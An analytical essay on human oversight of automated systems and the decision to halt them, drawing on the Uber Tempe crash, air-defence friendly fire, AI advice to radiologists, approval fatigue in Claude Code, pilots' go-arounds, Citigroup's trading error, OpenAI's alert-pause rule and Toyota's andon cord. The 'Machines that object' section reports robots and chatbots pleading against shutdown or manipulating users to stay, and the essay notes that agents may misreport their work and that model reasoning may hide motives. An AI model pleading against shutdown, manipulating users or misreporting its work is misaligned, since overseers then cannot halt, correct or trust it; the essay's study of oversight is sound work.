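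The car did not brake, because Uber had disabled emergency braking during computer control to reduce erratic behaviour, KQED reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings. Uber relied on the operator to intervene but had not designed the system to alert her, so she had to notice without help what the sensors had already detected.

The operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. According to the NTSB, she looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour. The car covered about 17 metres in that last second. SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* reports that investigators found an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to see and avoid Herzberg.

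The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and lacking measures against automation complacency. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but did not make spot checks, according to AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*. After the crash, Uber activated the braking systems, improved operator training and added a second driver.

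If a warning had sounded when the sensors first detected Herzberg, the operator would have had over five seconds to react, although someone looking up from a phone needs part of that time to take in the road. The warning might also have sounded for many harmless objects, and people learn to ignore alarms like that. Automatic braking would not have depended on the operator's attention. Uber had good reason to worry about sudden, needless braking, but removing automatic braking left the operator's attention to the road as the last safeguard.

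### Patriot and AEGIS

An organisation's training and instructions also affect whether operators question a machine. Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and can identify targets and fire without a human decision. When they operate this way, the operator's role is to halt an engagement.

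Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, which had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews too little practice in using judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which together killed three people in coalition aircraft. In some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person with formal control confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified target, in practice leaving the decision to the machine.

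The Navy relies more on its sailors. Several qualified people work on identifying a radar contact, even when AEGIS could do it automatically, and a training manual warns that the identification equipment may be faulty. Yet in 1988 the AEGIS cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, did not take in what it showed and reported a descending military aircraft.

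Two systems and a handful of incidents are too few to isolate the effect of training. The manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. A review of the Patriot incidents also blamed the displays and software. Still, the comparison gives reason to doubt that telling crews to be sceptical is enough. A crew trained to distrust its equipment can reject correct output, and stress makes crews more likely to make this mistake or to accept wrong output.

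### Doctors with AI advice

Medicine has the clearest measurements of experts following wrong AI suggestions. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the product's credibility, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

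| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Few clinics would keep a tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so the drop in accuracy shows how readers responded to bad advice but little about how often they would receive it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation from October 2026, also found that more training protected doctors in breast imaging (odds ratio 0.09). That is a very large effect, but it comes from about 20 trainees reading written case descriptions.

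Results from real clinics are more reassuring. The January 2026 randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier trained to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not performed little better than chance. The two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot, but it does not show whether they would have caught a serious mistake, because testing that would require a known mistake for them to catch.

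### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents face the same checking problem many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. But almost half of active users had also written standing rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to cover practically anything.

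To find out whether people were checking permission requests, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

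An automated check of the same commands blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It missed 116, and the testers stopped six of these, so a person reviewing every request would have caught about 5% of what the check missed. People might do better if they saw only the few requests the check was unsure about, but the experiment did not test that.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. Testers working on a dummy project also had less to lose than programmers working on their own code, though people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The fall within a session is the most useful finding for designing an approval process, because it suggests that each extra request weakens the checking of later ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude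 Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Users objected much more often when the agent proposed a whole plan and asked for approval, rejecting it 39% of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a plan leaves more room for differences of taste than a single command. But a programmer can also judge a plan against what she wanted, which is harder to do with one command late in a long series.

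The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift among experienced users from approving actions in advance to relying on an override.

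In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take almost the opposite view, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that long use of agents erodes the judgement, alertness and expertise that checking requires. They cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper draws on other studies and includes no experiment of its own.

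The interruption figures do not settle the dispute. A 9% rate does not show how many faults users missed, or whether they interrupted to correct an error or because they had changed their minds. If experienced users hand over longer pieces of work, each step also gives them more occasions to interrupt. People who found the agent frustrating may also have given up before their 750th session, so the remaining users may not be typical.

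Both sides may be partly right, about different periods. A person can tire over an afternoon of approvals and still learn over a year which kinds of work the agent tends to get wrong. The effect of experience probably depends on whether it includes failures. The students in Manzey's study became less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis after they had seen the aid fail once, but the number of correct diagnoses they had seen beforehand made no significant difference. Planting known faults in agents' longer tasks and comparing how many new and experienced users catch would be a better test than counting interruptions.

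### Remedies

Showing people a failure is the remedy with the best experimental support. In Manzey's second experiment, the aid gave half the students one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it failed again at the end, 2 of those 44 students accepted its diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The early failure also made students check more thoroughly throughout the session. They opened 97% of the necessary gauges, compared with 92% in the other group.

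Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which an aid made performance worse, since people made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Manzey's result suggests that a single failure may avoid this problem. The students' trust fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking carefully even after it had returned. A session of about two hours can't show whether the effect would last for months.

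Planted errors also measure how often people notice mistakes. If a company slips 20 fake duplicate invoices into the ledger over several months and the operator finds 14, her noticing rate is around 0.7. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.85, but that is still better than a guess. The fake invoices have to resemble real mistakes, or the score will overstate her noticing rate. She also needs a quick way to find out whether an error is planted, or she may dismiss a real one as a test.

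Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people to reduce fatigue and training them to recognise when they are tired, but they report no trial of rotation. The half-hour vigilance limit and the fall in refusals after 50 requests are both reasons to keep turns short. But if a newcomer needs 15 to 30 minutes to understand what a system is doing, changing people every half hour would leave someone half-informed on watch for much of the day. Overlapping turns would help, but two people would have to be paid for part of the time.

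To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. The invoice operator could reconcile one batch a week without the agent. Manzey's experiments support leaving some of the work to people, because students who carried out repairs themselves kept improving at them. But these students were just as likely to accept a first wrong diagnosis as those whose aid did everything. Manual practice prepares the operator to take over, but a company should not assume that it will also make her notice the agent's mistakes.

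Redesigning the screen has given mixed results. The 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of AI decisions do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. This favours giving the operator the evidence she needs for a quick comparison over a fluent explanation of the system's choice. Manzey and colleagues review experiments with pilots which suggest that having the system describe the problem and leave the choice of response to the person can also help. When an aid for handling ice on the aircraft was wrong, pilots did worse if it had also recommended what to do.

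Showing operators how uncertain the system is could help them focus their limited attention on the cases that need it. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and on the kinds of answer the system tended to misjudge. The workshops did not measure whether doing so would help them catch more errors.

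Such a display is useful only to the extent that the system is uncertain when it is wrong. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, which could have triggered a warning. But if the agent confidently classified a duplicate payment as routine, the payment would appear on the operator's screen without a warning.

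## Deciding that the evidence justifies a stop

The invoice operator who has noticed two equal payments to one supplier can't tell whether there were two deliveries or whether the agent is paying every invoice twice. She probably can't find out before midnight, so she has to act on how likely each explanation is.

### The stop threshold

Suppose a needless halt would cost the company $50,000 in late-payment charges and overtime, and a full night of duplicates would cost it $5 million that it could not recover. Call these sums C and L, and let p be the probability that the fault is real. If she halts the agent, the company loses C only if nothing was wrong, so halting costs (1 − p) × C on average. If she lets it run, the company loses L only if the fault is real, which costs p × L on average. Halting is cheaper when

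p × L > (1 − p) × C.

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C. The break-even probability, called the stop threshold, is therefore

p* = C / (C + L).

Here that is 50,000 / 5,050,000, or about 1%, so the company should want a halt even when she thinks the agent is 98% likely to be fine. Of fifty such halts, forty-nine would be needless and cost $2.45 million in total, but the other would save $5 million.

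The operator doesn't pay for either mistake herself. Her stakes are the trouble she will be in, which depends on managers, targets and liability rules. If a needless stop brings her 10 units of trouble and a missed one brings 15, she has reason to stop only when the chance of a fault is above 10 / (10 + 15), or 40%. The company's threshold is 1%, so between 1% and 40% the company wants a halt and she has reason to carry on. If she puts the chance of a fault at 20%, letting the agent run costs the company $1 million on average and halting it costs $40,000. For her, halting brings 8 units of trouble on average and carrying on brings 3.

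| Stakes | Needless stop | Missed stop | Stop threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | $50,000 | $5 million | 1% |
| The operator's | 10 units | 15 units | 40% |
| The operator's, with a lighter penalty for needless stops | 1 unit | 15 units | 6% |
| The operator's, with a heavier penalty for missed stops | 10 units | 150 units | 6% |

Her threshold depends only on the ratio between the two penalties, so a company can lower it to 6% either by cutting the penalty for a needless stop to a tenth or by multiplying the penalty for a missed stop by ten. The second method also gives her ten times as much reason to hide a missed stop. Neither method lowers her threshold to the company's 1%, which would require the penalty for a missed stop to be a hundred times the penalty for a needless one.

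The formula assumes that a halt prevents the whole loss. If a late halt prevents only half of it, the company's threshold doubles to about 2%. The formula also treats a large loss as a multiple of a small one, but a company that $5 million would bankrupt should halt at an even lower probability. Finally, it takes p as known, when the operator has only a hunch. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because she just has to judge whether p is clearly above 1%.

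The operator's figures leave out her conscience, which may well lead her to stop the system even when the penalties favour letting it run. They also depend on both kinds of mistake being discovered. Everyone will know about a needless stop by morning, but a missed one can look like a software fault that nobody could have caught. If only half of her missed stops are traced to her, the expected penalty for missing one falls from 15 units to 7.5, and her threshold for stopping rises to 57%.

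### How much an alarm proves

The company might try to help the operator by installing a monitor that raises an alarm when a payment run looks wrong. Suppose that ten runs in 10,000 are bad, and that the monitor catches 90% of bad runs and raises false alarms on 1% of good ones. It will flag nine of the bad runs and about 100 of the 9,990 good ones, so about 8% of its alarms will be real.

That is well above the company's threshold and far below the operator's. If she halts on every alarm, the company spends $5 million on needless stops and avoids $45 million in losses. She gets about 1,000 units of trouble, compared with 135 if she ignores every alarm. Ignoring alarms is therefore sensible given her stakes, though a manager who found out might call her complacent. If a needless stop caused her only 1 unit of trouble, halting on every alarm would cause her 100 units, making it slightly better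 for her than ignoring them.

Alarms also become less convincing as the agent improves. If only one run in 10,000 is bad, about 0.9% of the same monitor's alarms are real, just below the company's own threshold. The company should then want more evidence than the alarm alone before anyone stops the agent. For 40% of alarms to be real with ten bad runs, it would need to cut false alarms from 100 to about 13.

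A quick check before halting is often worthwhile, but how long it can last depends on how fast the harm builds up. Duplicate payments that all go out at midnight cause no loss until then. If the $5 million loss accumulated evenly over an hour, each minute of checking after an alarm would cost about $7,000 on average, while halting at once would cost about $46,000. After about seven minutes, checking would have cost as much as halting at once.

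### Pilots who land anyway

Airline pilots hesitate to abandon a landing even though they seldom get into trouble for it. The threshold suggests that people hesitate because stopping gets them into trouble, but that seems not to be the only reason.

An approach to a runway is unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft is off its path, too fast or too slow, descending too quickly or not yet set up to land. Most airlines then require a go-around, in which the crew abandon the landing, climb away and try again. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, found that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews land anyway in 95 to 97% of those cases.

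To find out why, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots anonymously. About half had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around in the previous five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots one of the two events to describe. On a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable the situation had seemed, pilots describing a landing gave an average rating of 2.4, and those describing a go-around gave 4.2. Depending on the group, 3 to 7% of pilots said that their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while 43 to 50% said that it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach.

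Fear of punishment therefore can't be the main explanation. The pilots who landed mostly thought they could manage the problem, so their estimate of p in the formula was low. Some of them were probably right, because the go-arounds happened in worse conditions. Pilots reported wind shear, a sudden change in wind, in 20% of go-arounds and 13% of landings. Memory may also have affected the reports, since a pilot who landed safely has reason to remember the approach as manageable.

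Commitment to the original plan also seems to have contributed. An earlier Foundation study of 76 accidents and serious incidents found this commitment, which pilots call "press-on-itis", in 42% of them. Blajev and Curtis argue that cockpit routine can encourage it. A pilot who calls "Landing" at a set height has announced what will happen next, and the crew may stop considering a go-around. Colleagues can also encourage a go-around. Among pilots describing a go-around, 56% remembered somebody prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those describing a landing.

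Crews report that about one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, so a needless one adds physical risk as well as delay. Many pilots consider the official criteria unrealistic, partly because the same limits apply to a long dry runway and a short wet one. But a Foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft run off the runway, concluded that a go-around would have prevented 83% of them.

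Both views can be correct because a crew sees only its own flights. Nearly every unstable approach ends in an ordinary landing, and each such landing makes the next unstable approach seem more acceptable. An invoice operator who has let fifty odd-looking payments through without harm has learned to accept them in the same way.

### Warnings that people click past

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based brokerage meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of their value, creating an order worth $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the events almost minute by minute.

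The trader checked the size of the order, but only in one field. A price feed was missing that day and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. A pop-up then showed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and these removed $248 billion of the order. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. One of these should have flagged the order's total value, but its message was only that the total was unavailable because market data was missing.

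A final box then showed the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. Other controls blocked much of this, but the firm's systems still sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges. About 14 minutes after placing the order, the trader noticed a strange position in another program and cancelled it. The firm lost $48 million.

The PRA criticised a design that traders could easily click through, but the sheer number of warnings, 711, does not seem to be the full explanation. The trader also clicked past the final box, which was short and showed the correct figure. By then the trader had already checked the size and found the expected number, so the box may have looked like a formality, and better wording would not necessarily have helped.

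Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard block on the total since 2013, and the FCA found that this block would have cancelled the entire order. The London desk got its own, set at $4 billion, eleven days after the error. Leaving a decision to a person makes sense when the answer depends on circumstances. An order for $444 billion from a desk that meant to sell $58 million is practically certain to be a mistake, so stopping it does not require anyone's judgement.

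### Waiting for someone else

Two other teams at Citigroup could have warned the trader. The team that normally monitored the firm's own orders was on scheduled leave, so a desk that usually monitored clients' orders was covering. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. While the market fell, its staff phoned the firm's trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. The other team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team emailed the covering desk about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

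The notices do not establish what the staff on the covering desk were thinking, and the staff may not have connected the fall with their own firm. But the arrangement made it easy to assume that somebody else was dealing with the alerts. Social psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. An article by IRMI, a publisher of guidance on insurance and risk, applies the idea to construction workers who may stop unsafe work. It cites an experiment by Darley and Latané in which 70% of people helped a woman in distress when they were the only witness, and about 40% when others were present.

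People in doubt also look at how others are reacting. On a building site where nobody seems worried, a worried worker may decide that the others know something he doesn't, while each of them reasons the same way about him. According to the article, he may also expect a supervisor to decide afterwards that he overreacted.

A crowd can make each person less likely to act and still contain someone who does. This is compatible with the CCTV research in which somebody intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But on a night shift of two or three people, few others can act if one person hesitates. It therefore helps to send each alert to one named person, then to another if the first does not answer within a few minutes.

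### Machines that object

After an operator decides to halt an AI agent, the agent may produce a reason not to. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested how people respond to such an objection. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For half of them, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

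Of the 43 people whose robot objected to being switched off, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who did switch off an objecting robot took 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for a silent one. Some who left it on explained that they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will, while others were curious, surprised or afraid of doing something wrong. People hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds, when the robot had been businesslike rather than friendly until it objected, perhaps because the plea was so out of character.

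The experimenter had offered a free choice, however, and nothing bad would happen if the robot stayed on. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, instead told 106 students to switch the same type of robot off after finishing a task with it. When the robot asked them not to because it was afraid of the dark, 35 (33%) left it on, including some who told the experimenter that they did not know what to do. There was no group with a silent robot, so it is unclear how many would have left it on anyway. Putting participants in charge of the robot, rather than on an equal footing with it, made no significant difference to how many left it on.

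An AI system does not seem to need a body to make people hesitate. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied chatbots that respond to a goodbye with an emotional message, such as a plea to stay. The Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) reports that users stayed longer and sent more messages under all six tactics tested, although some felt angry or guilty. Leaving a conversation is a much smaller matter than halting an agent at work, and none of these studies tested trained operators with a system that was doing damage.

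Under this threshold, an objection from the agent should change the operator's decision only if it bears on the probability of a fault, the loss from carrying on or the loss from halting. A plea about fear of the dark bears on none of these, but a message that the agent is halfway through a bank transfer bears on the loss from halting. Since a faulty agent may also misreport its own work, she should check the bank's records before relying on that message.

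### Rules fixed in advance

All these sources of delay act on a person who has to decide under pressure. An organisation can make part of the decision beforehand. *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, describes how airlines do this with *gates*, heights at which an approach must meet set criteria for the crew to continue. Citigroup's hard blocks work similarly, but software enforces them.

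OpenAI's rule of August 2026 gives staff half an hour to investigate a serious alert and sets a higher standard of evidence for continuing than for stopping. When monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" that the alert is false. The rule accompanies monitoring of all tool use by OpenAI's Astra models, and of training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as "required", a stronger word than OpenAI's "expected".

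Usually the person who wants to stop a system has to make the case, so the system keeps running if the evidence is still unclear when time runs out. Under OpenAI's rule, unclear evidence leads to a pause. This suits alarms like those in the example, where 92% are false and few of the real ones will come with proof. The deadline also prevents staff from investigating indefinitely while the system runs, as Knight Capital's staff did. An engineer who pauses a training run can cite the rule instead of defending her own suspicion, which makes a needless stop less risky for her.

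The monitor's 109 alarms show why the choice of rule matters. Suppose that in half an hour staff can prove, without error, that 80 of the 100 false alarms are false and three of the nine real ones are real, and that no harm occurs in that time. These proportions are invented, as are the costs, which are the same as before.

| Rule | Needless stops | Real faults left running | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
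| Halt at every alarm | 100 | 0 | $5 million |
| Halt unless staff prove the alarm false | 20 | 0 | $1 million |
| Halt only if staff prove the alarm real | 0 | 6 | $30 million |

Reversing the burden of proof is by far the cheapest option here, but that result assumes that faults do no damage during the half hour of investigation. Halting at every alarm adds 80 needless stops, or $4 million, yet it would be cheaper if more than about one real fault in eleven did its full damage while staff were investigating. Wrongly clearing a single real alarm costs as much as 100 needless stops, which is a reason to require that staff clear alarms "conclusively". That standard is hard to meet when the evidence includes a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research, some of it from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, showing that such reasoning does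 not always reflect a model's motives or goals.

The main objection to the rule is that false alarms become expensive. Pausing a large training run can idle a lot of expensive hardware, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. If a needless pause cost $1 million instead of $50,000, halting at every alarm would cost $100 million, more than the $45 million it saved. Pausing unless staff prove the alarm false would cost $20 million, still less than the $30 million lost by waiting for proof that it is real. That advantage disappears when a needless pause costs $1.5 million, and above that the company would need a better monitor, faster investigators or a cheaper kind of pause.

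A less visible danger is that people weaken the rule to avoid the expense. Investigators under pressure to restart a run may begin to accept "probably false" as conclusive, or somebody may adjust the monitor to raise fewer alarms. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5% from where the order began. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the limit to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the error of May 2022.

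Pilots show that people may also ignore a rule. The rule for abandoning a landing, or going around, is clear and nearly universal, yet crews break it at least 95% of the time. Blajev and Curtis recommend making the criteria more realistic and agreeing any exceptions before the pressure begins. For example, if the rule is to go around unless the aircraft has touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway, a crew bound for a long dry runway might agree before descending to allow ten seconds. They also recommend automated alerts that state facts and repeat until the problem is gone, which may be the most effective single measure. A couple of airlines have told the Foundation that their crews comply almost every time, so the usual rate is not inevitable.

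OpenAI's rule has a similar weakness, because it tells three teams to act but still depends on somebody to pause the run. Staff took about two and a half hours to stop the September training run, though this may not have broken the rule, which covers only the highest-priority alerts. To learn whether staff follow the rule, OpenAI could set a compliance target and follow up every case of non-compliance without punishing anyone, as Blajev and Curtis ask airlines to do. Those cases would be the alerts that went more than half an hour without anyone clearing them or pausing the run.

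## Giving workers the authority to stop

Even an operator who is sure that a system should be stopped may not know whether she is allowed to stop it. Some organisations settle this in advance by giving workers stop authority, which is a recognised right, and sometimes a duty, to halt work without asking permission. The best-known example is the andon cord, a rope or button that Toyota assembly workers use to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. Other carmakers have installed the same cord, but workers in at least one factory rarely used it.

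### Toyota's line stop

Toyota explained its system to outsiders in a booklet of April 1992. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*, by the American management consultant Mark Graban, quotes the passage on the cord, which gives this sequence:

1. A worker anywhere on the line notices something abnormal and pulls an overhead rope or pushes a button.
2. A lamp with the number of that worker's station lights up on a large signboard, the *andon* (Japanese for "lantern").
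3. The supervisor rushes to the station and helps to correct the problem while the line keeps moving.
4. At the next "fixed position", which marks the end of one full job, the line stops.

When a Toyota worker pulls the cord, the line stops only if the problem isn't solved first. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, which puts the time between the pull and the stop at about 5 to 30 seconds. In most cases, the team leader who answers the call solves the problem within that time and pulls the cord again, so the line never stops.

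Stopping at a fixed position gives the leader time to arrive. It also makes the halt safer, because everyone on the line is between jobs and nobody has to break off with a part half fitted. Small stocks of cars between sections, worth about ten minutes of work in total, let the other sections carry on during a short stop.

The cord is one application of *jidoka*, the principle that work should stop at the first abnormality so that a defect does not travel further. Toyota translates the word loosely as "automation with a human touch" and traces the idea to its founder's looms, including one from 1896 that stopped itself when a thread broke. The weaver no longer had to watch for broken threads, and with later models one person could look after several dozen machines, according to Shook (2009), in *How NUMMI Changed Its Culture*. On an automated line, the equipment detects the fault, stops and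 lights the signboard. In Uber's test car in Tempe, by contrast, a person had to watch a machine that would not alert her.

### Why a pull is cheap

Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping the line costs $900 in lost production and that a defect costs $1,500 to find and repair if it leaves the station. If every pull stopped the line at once, pulling would save money only when the chance of a real defect was above 900 / 1,500, or 60%. (This formula is simpler than the invoice agent's because a line stop costs the same whether or not the defect is real.) If the team leader instead settles nineteen calls out of twenty before the line reaches the fixed position, the average pull costs $45 in lost production and saves money whenever the chance of a defect is above 3%. A worker with a vague doubt should therefore pull without first working out whether it justifies a stop, because the leader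 will help to decide that.

Giving workers the authority to stop the line adds to Toyota's wage bill, because team leaders must be available to respond. Its Takaoka plant in Japan had about one team leader for every eight workers, and leaders reached a worker's station within seconds after a cord was pulled, according to Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaoka Plant* (2012). Workers pulled the cords almost constantly, but the line rarely stopped.

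Pulling the rope also has drawbacks for the worker herself, which the 1992 booklet does not deal with. Graban points out that it lights a lamp with her station's number on it and ties her to whatever happens next, whereas if she lets a doubtful part go by, she can still finish her shift at the usual time. He thinks that whether she pulls it again depends on how the supervisor behaves in the first ten seconds at the station, especially if she has just been wrong twice in a row. It probably also helps that lamps come on throughout the day, because one more does not single anyone out.

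John Shook, who worked for Toyota in the 1980s, saw the opposite arrangement at another company's plant near Detroit in 1995. A worker fitted the wrong part and realised it only after the car had moved on. He had no cord to pull and no team leader nearby. A red button about 30 paces away would have shut down the entire line at once and brought a supervisor, whose help Shook suspects the worker would not have welcomed. The worker did nothing, and the car went on with the wrong part.

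### Counting the pulls

*The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007), a BBC report, describes a worker at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, who pulled the cord because a seat-belt fitting was not right. Five colleagues gathered round, saw why it would not screw in properly and fixed it. Workers there pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. Workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week, according to the same report, quoted in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007).

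*The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992), a study of NUMMI, the Californian factory that General Motors and Toyota ran together, gives a third figure. NUMMI's head of manufacturing estimated about 100 pulls a day on the final assembly line and 30 minutes of stoppage per shift. With two shifts, that is about 50 pulls per shift, and 30 minutes is about 6% of an eight-hour shift. Gemba Academy, a training company, gives a much higher figure of 5,000 pulls a day for Georgetown, taken from Toyota's virtual tour of the plant.

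| Plant | Figure reported | Pulls per working day, assuming five days a week |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota, Georgetown (BBC) | 2,000 a week | 400 |
| Toyota, Georgetown (Toyota's tour) | 5,000 a day | 5,000 |
| NUMMI, final assembly only | about 100 a day | 100 |
| Ford, Dearborn | 2 a week | 0.4 |

One Georgetown figure is more than twelve times the other. The higher may include every call for help and the lower only those that stopped the line, but neither source explains its counting method. Even the lower figure is a thousand times Ford's, and Ford is unlikely to have had only a thousandth as many problems.

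A high number of cord pulls is not a goal in itself. NUMMI's head of manufacturing measured progress by the gradual fall in pulls and stoppage time. Taiichi Ohno, who built much of Toyota's system, held that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. A manager can tell which by checking how many cars need repair at the end of the line. Fewer pulls mean the work is improving if repairs fall too, but otherwise workers have probably stopped calling for help.

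### NUMMI and the plants that copied the cord

GM closed its factory in Fremont, California, in 1982. It had some of the worst productivity and quality in the company, absenteeism of about 25% and more than 700 unresolved grievances. NUMMI opened in the same buildings in 1984, with Toyota in charge of production. About 85% of the workers it hired came from the old plant, and the same union represented them.

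Shook, who helped train these workers, reports that GM colleagues doubted that it was wise to give them the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that it meant to give the workers "the obligation to stop whenever they find a problem". In exchange, it promised that a team leader would come to help within the job cycle of about one minute.

Adler reproduces a 1986 comparison by John Krafcik, who had worked at NUMMI as an engineer. A higher reliability score is better.

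| Plant | Labour hours per car | *Consumer Reports* reliability score |
|---|---|---|
| GM Framingham | 40.7 | 2.1–3.0 |
| GM Fremont, before closure | 43.1 | 2.6–3.0 |
| NUMMI | 20.8 | 3.6–3.8 |
| Toyota Takaoka | 18.0 | 3.8–4.0 |

Differences in the cars and the machinery explain part of the gap. After Krafcik adjusted for differences such as size and the number of welds, Framingham needed 30.8 hours and NUMMI 19.6. Absenteeism at NUMMI averaged 2.5%, and workers filed only about 30 grievances in the plant's first four years.

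These results can't show how much the cord contributed, because Toyota changed almost everything else. Teams wrote their own work standards and rotated between jobs. They also worked harder, since jobs at NUMMI filled about 57 seconds of every minute, whereas GM's engineers had set jobs to fill about 45. The car was a proven Toyota design and easy to build. Workers also had reason to fear losing their jobs again, since about 40% of those GM had laid off were still unemployed at the end of 1983. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, granted that the closure had made people more receptive, but said they would have gone back to their old ways under the old management. Adler, who interviewed 16 managers, workers and union officials, gives most weight to workers' role in designing their own jobs, and concedes that a single case can't prove a theory.

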